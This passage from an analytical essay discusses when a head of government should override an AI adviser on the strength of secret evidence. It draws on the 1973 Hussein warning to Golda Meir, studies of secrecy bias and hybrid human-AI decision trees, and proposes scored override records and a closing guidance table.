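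Leaders can also overrate their evidence in good faith. In *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, Adam, Kuang and Xie studied professional economic forecasters, who get regular feedback on their forecasts. The researchers separated the effect of public news on the forecasts from the effect of all other information. For almost every variable, the forecasters overreacted to the other information, and the estimates indicated that they were strongly overconfident in their private information.

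The aide can allow for this by testing a weaker version of the leader's claim. If a leader who claims a ratio of 2 usually has evidence that supports only 1.4, the chance that the ally joins is 38%, and the adviser should still recommend withdrawing. Choosing the right discount for a particular leader requires a record of earlier claims, and a standard discount would give too little weight to a leader whose evidence is good.

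### When the adviser doesn't believe it

On 25 September 1973 King Hussein of Jordan warned Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister, of war. Their countries were formally at war, but the two leaders had been meeting secretly for years. Hussein flew to a guesthouse north of Tel Aviv belonging to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Brookings' *Enigma* reconstructs the meeting from Israeli and Jordanian accounts. The king said that a very sensitive source in Syria had reported the Syrian army in "pre-jump positions", ready to attack. When Meir asked whether Egypt would join in, he said he thought the two would cooperate, but he gave no date for an attack.

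Meir did roughly what this procedure recommends. Intelligence officers listening from another room heard the king's own words, and Meir telephoned her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, during the meeting. The next day Dayan discussed the warning with Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, and Zeira's deputy Aryeh Shalev, who thought it vague and probably guesswork. Dayan agreed that war was unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, before Israel had mobilised its reserves, which made up 80% of its army.

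The analysts had a theory that led them to discount the warning. A highly placed Egyptian source had told Israel that Egypt wouldn't attack without long-range bombers and missiles, and Israeli intelligence concluded that the Arab states wouldn't start a war they were bound to lose. Zusia Keniezer, who ran the Jordan desk and had studied the king closely, was listening and took him seriously. He told Shalev that war with both countries was coming, but Shalev called him an alarmist. Keniezer also passed the gist of the warning to the head of the Syrian desk, who didn't routinely see information from the king.

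Meron Medzini, then Meir's spokesman, lists several of the sceptics' reasons in *Revisiting the Hussein Warning to Golda Meir*, published by the Middle East Institute, New Delhi. Hussein had warned in April and May that war was inevitable, and Israel had gone on an expensive alert. Zeira had judged war unlikely then, and no war came. Hussein had also promised that American tanks supplied to Jordan would not cross the River Jordan, but they did in the 1967 war. He had his own motives, including a fear that a war would drive Palestinians into his kingdom.

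But the spring alert was a poor test of Hussein's reliability. Medzini writes that Egypt and Syria postponed their attack partly because of it. If so, Hussein's earlier warning may have been right, and the analysts counted it as a false alarm because Israel's response had helped delay the attack.

The analysts also seem to have asked whether war was likely, when the decision depended on whether it was likely enough to justify a call-up. Suppose, for illustration, that calling up the reserves costs 1 and saves 10 if war comes, so a call-up is justified once the chance of war passes 10%. If the analysts put that chance at 4%, and the king was three times as likely to give this warning if an attack was coming as if none was, the chance rises to 11%. War is still unlikely, but Israel should call up its reserves. Dayan took a smaller step of this kind. He thought war improbable but sent an armoured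 brigade to the Golan Heights, doubling the number of tanks there. Brookings credits this reinforcement with saving the Israeli defence.

An AI adviser could make the analysts' mistake if its inputs are full of reports that share one theory. A model can also discount good evidence without having a theory, as Opus 5 did when it mostly ignored credible sources in Shapira and colleagues' tests. If the president's assurance about the hill moves the adviser's estimate only from 30% to 31%, the aide should ask whether it disputes the percentage of allies who would give such an assurance and join, or the percentage who would give one and not join, each taken as a share of its own group. If the adviser replies that 86% of the allies who wouldn't join would also give such an assurance, the aide can look for evidence on that one number.

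Including the source's record can also help. The models that Shapira and colleagues tested followed a source more often when the prompt listed a higher past accuracy rate for it. For Hussein, the aide would have needed to enter the broken promise about the tanks and the spring warnings, and note that the alert may have prevented the attack. The aide should also make sure the information reaches every part of the system that needs it. A government with many specialised advisers, like the 32 in the United Arab Emirates, could repeat the Israeli mistake by giving the information to the adviser that covers Jordan but not the one that covers Syria.

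None of this can show whether an adviser that keeps its view is stubborn or right. Zeira gave much the same answer in the spring, when no war came, and in the autumn, when one did. If the adviser has seen the evidence, disputes a particular number and can point to cases that support its figure, the disagreement is no longer about private knowledge. A leader who then reinforces the hill is choosing their own judgement of the shared evidence over the adviser's.

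## Deciding, and keeping a record, when the knowledge cannot be shared

Sometimes a promise of secrecy or a source's safety stops the leader from giving the adviser even a disguised version of the evidence. Time may also be short, as when the enemy is an hour from the hill, but the leader can usually still dictate one sentence. The leader is more likely to lack time to check the evidence than to share it, so a small step that gains a day, such as holding the hill overnight, may be the best choice.

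### Why secrecy makes a claim look stronger

Secrecy makes a claim harder to check and tends to make people overrate it. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, tested this in three experiments by giving people the same information and changing only whether it was labelled secret or public.

In the first experiment, 97 Americans recruited online played State Department advisers and rated whether the United States should support each of four foreign politicians, from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour). They read one good fact and one bad fact about each. Some learned that the bad fact was classified and the good one public, and others learned the reverse. Support averaged 2.53 when the bad fact was classified and 3.01 when the good fact was (*how secrecy can distort data*, 2013).

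In the second experiment, 56 students read two real policy papers from the 1990s, one by the State Department and one by the National Security Council, that took different sides on a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru. Only one carried a stamp showing that it had once been secret. Students rated the quality of the council's paper 8 out of 11 on average with the stamp and 6.89 without it. Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, reports a smaller overall gap, 7.46 against 6.93.

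The third experiment, which the researchers described in *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* in The New York Times, matters most for a cabinet. People read a real 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan, and then heard that the National Security Council had used it to make decisions. Those who believed the memo had been secret rated it more accurate and the council's actions wiser. Ministers may therefore approve an override more readily if they hear that it rests on a secret than if they hear the secret itself.

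These effects are modest, and the participants in the first two experiments were online workers and students. Secrecy can also be a fair sign of quality. Richey summarises the researchers' explanation that secret information is sometimes better, much as a tip about a company's shares is valuable because few people have it. A leader would be wrong, though, to count secrecy as further evidence after judging what the secret says.

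Experience may be slow to correct a leader's overconfidence in secret information. In late 1968 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on the Vietnam War for the Pentagon and the RAND research institute, warned Henry Kissinger, who was about to join the government. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the warning from Ellsberg's memoir. Kissinger would soon receive perhaps 15 or 20 clearances above top secret. Ellsberg predicted that he would first be exhilarated, then feel like a fool for having written about these subjects without the information, and after about two weeks think that everyone without it was a fool. Ellsberg expected him to need two or three years to learn that secret reports are often wrong and can mislead as badly as a newspaper.

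Ellsberg worried most about what would happen in the meantime. Whenever someone without the clearances gave advice, Kissinger would wonder whether they would say the same if they knew what he knew. Ellsberg said officials find this question so tiring that they eventually "just stop listening". He had seen it happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself. This is one man's recollection, written decades later, but a leader could easily treat an AI adviser the same way.

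Access to secrets also brings status. Swedish Defence University's *Secrets confer status online* (2026) describes a study by David Bergman of how people signal that they have secret information without revealing it, which creates clear hierarchies within groups. A minister who says "if you had seen what I've seen" may win an argument even if the secret is irrelevant to it.

### Deciding with the evidence still secret

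As with evidence the adviser can see, the leader should write down an estimate before opening the recommendation. The leader then discounts the estimate for overconfidence and compares it with the adviser's switching point, which was 40% for the hill. Suppose the secret is half as strong as the leader thinks, so it would take two such secrets to move the adviser's 30% as far as the leader moved it. An estimate of 45% should then be 37%, and the leader would need an initial estimate of at least 51% to justify reinforcing. An estimate of 80% would fall to 57% and still justify it.

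Comparing any estimate of the ally's help with the switching point also shows what the adviser would recommend if it knew about the call. The leader doesn't have to answer that question by imagination, which Ellsberg thought wore officials out.

Next, one person with the necessary clearance and no part in the decision should see the evidence. That person checks that the evidence exists and means what the leader thinks it means, and writes down an estimate before hearing the leader's. A retired ambassador who knows the ally well would suit the job better than a minister who has already argued for holding the hill. A leader who has promised to tell nobody can ask the ally's president for permission to tell one person. If she refuses, the leader learns that she hasn't prepared for anyone else to act on her promise.

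Governments have long given some outsiders access to secrets, but leaks threaten that access. In 1971 Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. That July Francis Bator, a Harvard professor, wrote to Kissinger asking him not to respond by restricting the clearances of "the right set of outsiders." Bator counted himself among them, according to the covering memo, *Francis Bator Writes on Security Clearances* (Davis, 1971). A government that wants an outsider to read secret material in a crisis should therefore choose and clear that person beforehand.

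### Independent judgements and a tie-breaker

Researchers have tested a similar arrangement called a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

*Beyond AI advice* compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. Its ten datasets cover more than 41,000 human judgements on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and criminal rearrest. The researchers worked out the tree's results by pairing people who had judged the same cases without help. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

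The gain came from the cases where the person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was right, people who saw its advice switched to its answer 34% of the time, while the independent tie-breaker agreed with it 71% of the time. The tie-breaker was worse at catching the AI's errors. It rejected wrong answers 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who saw the advice. But the AI was right in 77% of cases, so the tree gained more than it lost.

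If people are right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the person is right and the tie-breaker agrees with the person. The third covers cases where only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees with the AI.

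The formula also shows when the tree fails. Suppose the leader and the tie-breaker are each right 60% of the time, the adviser is right 90% of the time, and they face 100 decisions with two options each.

| Leader | Adviser | Decisions | Right after the tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 54 | 54 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | 3.6 |
| Wrong | Right | 36 | 21.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 79.2 |

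The tree is right about 79% of the time, which is much better than the leader alone but worse than following the adviser. The tie-breaker has to settle 42 disagreements, and the adviser is right in 36 of them. Even if the tie-breaker caught the adviser's error in all of the other six, the tree would do worse than the adviser if the tie-breaker wrongly sided with the leader more than six times.

A tie-breaker who knows only what the adviser knows is unlikely to be that good, but one who has read the secret evidence might be. If that tie-breaker backed the leader in five of the six cases where the leader was right, and in only three of the 36 where the leader was wrong, the tree would be right 92% of the time.

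The reader also has to be willing to disagree with the leader. If the reader always sided with the leader, the tree would be right only as often as the leader, which is 60% of the time. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method works best when the people and the AI are about equally accurate and don't tend to make the same mistakes. It also notes that people's errors tend to resemble other people's more than a machine's. Two of its six datasets cover geopolitical forecasting, but none includes a person who held a secret.

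A head of government won't let a retired ambassador have the deciding vote, so the reader's opinion isn't binding. But if the reader agrees with the AI adviser after seeing the secret evidence, the leader has little reason left to override it.

### What to write down

In his 1954 book, Meehl proposed counting how often clinicians had been right when they insisted that a case was different. If they had done worse than the formula in such cases, others should ignore the claim, however sure the clinicians felt. This is why he wanted them to state their odds in advance.

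An override record applies the same idea to a leader. The leader writes it on the day of the decision, and it has to be specific enough for a stranger to score. For the hill, it might contain:

- The decision. "Reinforced the hill on 4 March. The adviser recommended withdrawing, with a 30% chance that the ally would join and a switching point of 40%."
- The claim. "The ally's president told me on 3 March that her troops would join if the enemy attacked."
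- The odds. "75%."
- What would show it wrong. "The enemy attacks and no allied troops arrive within ten days."
- A date for opening. "4 March in five years' time."

The leader should state the odds as a number. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* found that officials had similar biases whether they answered in numbers or in words, so saying "very likely" doesn't protect a leader from overconfidence, and it makes the overconfidence harder to measure.

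The record should include a score for the claim, separate from any judgment of the decision, because people will learn whether allied troops arrived but not what would have happened if the army had withdrawn. A simple score is the squared difference between the stated chance and the result, where the result is 1 if the ally joined and 0 if it didn't. If the troops arrive, the leader's 75% scores 0.06 and the adviser's 30% scores 0.49. If they don't, the scores are 0.56 and 0.09. Over many claims, whoever has the lower average has been the better judge.

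If the enemy never attacks, the claim that the ally would come remains untested and should get no score, though leaders may be tempted to count it as a success. The record should also include times when the leader had a secret, wrote down an estimate and still followed the adviser. These cases test the leader's private knowledge as well as overrides do, and such evidence is scarce.

### What the record can prove

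When there are only two options, a leader whose overrides are right half the time adds nothing. Such a leader would still have about a 5% chance of getting 8 or more of 10 overrides right by luck. So 8 out of 10 is fairly good evidence of skill, but few leaders will override an adviser ten times on major questions. With three overrides, even a perfect score is weak evidence, since luck would produce it one time in eight.

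A skilled leader can also fall short on this record. A leader whose overrides are right 70% of the time would get at least 8 out of 10 right only about 38% of the time. And if 20 leaders' overrides were no better than coin flips, there would be about a two in three chance that at least one leader got 8 or more out of 10 right, and people would probably credit that leader with good instincts.

A short record can be enough to show that a leader's stated odds are far too high, but not that the leader is good at overriding. Suppose a leader writes 90% beside each of four claims and three turn out to be false. If each claim really had a 90% chance of being true, a result at least that bad would happen only about once in 270 times.

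Pooling records helps when each leader has made only a few overrides. If several leaders made 100 overrides between them and 60 were right, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because coin flips do that well only about 3% of the time. A government could pool the records of successive leaders, or include ministers, who make many more decisions. It should record overrides based on private assurances, political limits and readings of rivals separately, since leaders may be good at judging one and bad at another.

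A record pooled across leaders gives a better starting estimate for the next leader than evidence from sales forecasting or bail hearings. But it doesn't show whether that leader is better or worse than the others, and an old record may mislead. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in American intelligence estimates, which found that the judgements were overconfident at first and improved over time. AI advisers improve too, so overrides of a weak adviser will be right more often than overrides of its successor.

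### Leaks, politics and records laws

A spy could steal a written note of a secret promise, or an official could leak it. Kennedy refused to put the trade over the Turkish missiles in writing, and he might have refused to write an override record for the same reason. The leader can reduce the risk by leaving the ally's name out of the main record and giving the reader the full note on paper.

Even a sealed note reveals that a secret exists. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) distinguishes a deep secret, where outsiders don't know that anything is hidden, from a shallow one, where they know that they lack a particular piece of information. If people know that an override record exists, a deep secret becomes a shallow one. This allows a parliament to ask for the record later, but it could also alert an enemy who notices a new entry the day after a telephone call. To hide the timing, the office could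 file one sealed envelope every week, most of them containing blank paper.

Leaders also have political reasons to avoid keeping a record. An opponent would be eager to publish a leader's mistakes alongside the odds the leader gave. Friedman notes that US intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted systematic scoring of their judgements because it could expose analysts to excessive criticism. In every group he surveyed, officials said that such feedback was new to them. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that some secrecy is justified because advisers are more candid in private. Leaders would probably also state more honest odds if they knew that nobody would open the note before they left office.

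The opposite danger is that the leader opens only the records of decisions that succeeded. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) found, in two survey experiments on nationally representative samples, that selective hints in the form of unattributed comments from officials could raise public support for using force by leading people to infer that the policy was succeeding. The opening date should therefore be fixed in advance, and all records due on that date should be opened together.

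All this depends on someone other than the leader keeping the record. In the United States, the nearly 50-year-old Presidential Records Act governs the preservation of White House papers. The Justice Department has issued a memorandum declaring it unconstitutional, according to the American Historical Association's *AHA Files Lawsuit to Defend the Presidential Records Act*. The association and the watchdog group American Oversight sued. A court blocked the administration's move, and former national archivists are among those who have asked an appeals court to uphold the block, according to American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026).

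*Do Americans own the president's papers?* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the administration argues papers created in the White House belong to Trump, not the public, and that the case could reach the Supreme Court. At the appeals hearing in October 2026, judges pressed the government's lawyer on the limits of the president's authority over his own work documents (Law360, *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*). If the administration wins, a president could presumably take home or destroy the record of an override. Other governments have their own laws, but any of them could give a sealed copy to a court or national archive that the leader doesn't control.

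### Why the leader should keep the final say

There are reasons to let a leader keep the power to override the adviser even if the record, once opened, shows that only three of the leader's ten overrides were right. Feaver's argument from accountability still applies, because voters can remove the leader but not the adviser. The adviser's record could also become a poor guide without anyone noticing, for example after its supplier replaces the underlying model.

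Economists have added an argument about incentives. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an organisation that can let either an employee or an AI system make a decision. The AI's choices fit the organisation's aims better, but the employee can learn useful things about the options by making an effort, and has less reason to do so if the AI will decide. An organisation that needs this effort may therefore do better to let the employee decide. In the model, the organisation may even invest less in making the AI reliable, or choose one that is somewhat biased.

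A head of government who could never override the adviser would have less reason to spend two hours with the enemy's president or to press an ally for exact words. Allies might also stop confiding in a leader who couldn't act on what they said. The adviser would then lose information that the leader could have shared with it in the many cases where secrecy allows.

The argument is limited because it comes from a theoretical model of employees, and leaders meet each other for many reasons besides gathering information for a decision. A leader without the power to override could still influence the outcome by telling the adviser something new, so some of the incentive to gather information would remain. The argument also assumes that the information is worth having. It therefore gives little reason to protect overrides based on a rival's tired face, compared with those based on a promise that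 specifies a date and a number of troops.

A poor record should change how the leader uses the power. If only half the claims a leader rated 80% likely came true, the aide can treat the next 80% as 50% before comparing it with the switching point. The government can also require the reader to see the evidence, or impose a day's delay when the situation allows one. The leader can still go ahead, but must do so knowing the record.

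The table applies to claims that would cross the switching point if they were true. For any other claim, the leader should follow the recommendation. "Share first" means giving the evidence to the adviser or, if that is impossible, to the cleared reader. Acting at once requires something close to Meehl's four marks, or a decision that doesn't depend on private knowledge.

| Kind of claim | What to do | Why |
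|---|---|---|
| The leader's own secret promise or decision, within the leader's power to carry out | Act at once, and tell the adviser when possible | The leader knows it exists and controls whether it happens |
| An ally's exact promise, with a written record and visible preparation, when delay would lose the hill | Act at once, and write the override record the same day | The evidence is strong and waiting costs more than checking |
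| The same promise, when there is time | Share first | The adviser may know why the ally can't deliver |
| A private count of votes, or a coalition partner's threat to leave | Share first | The adviser may find terms that would pass |
| A specific offer that a rival made in front of an interpreter | Share first | Others can check the words and judge whether a bluffer would say them |
| A vague promise, or one that the ally won't prepare for | Follow the recommendation | An ally that won't come could easily say the same |
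| A feeling about what voters will accept | Follow the recommendation, unless a poll or a vote count supports the feeling | Politicians' estimates of opinion are often far off |
| An impression of a rival's mood or character | Follow the recommendation | People are barely better than chance at spotting lies |
| A preference about what to risk | Act on it, and call it a preference | It needs authority and no secret |
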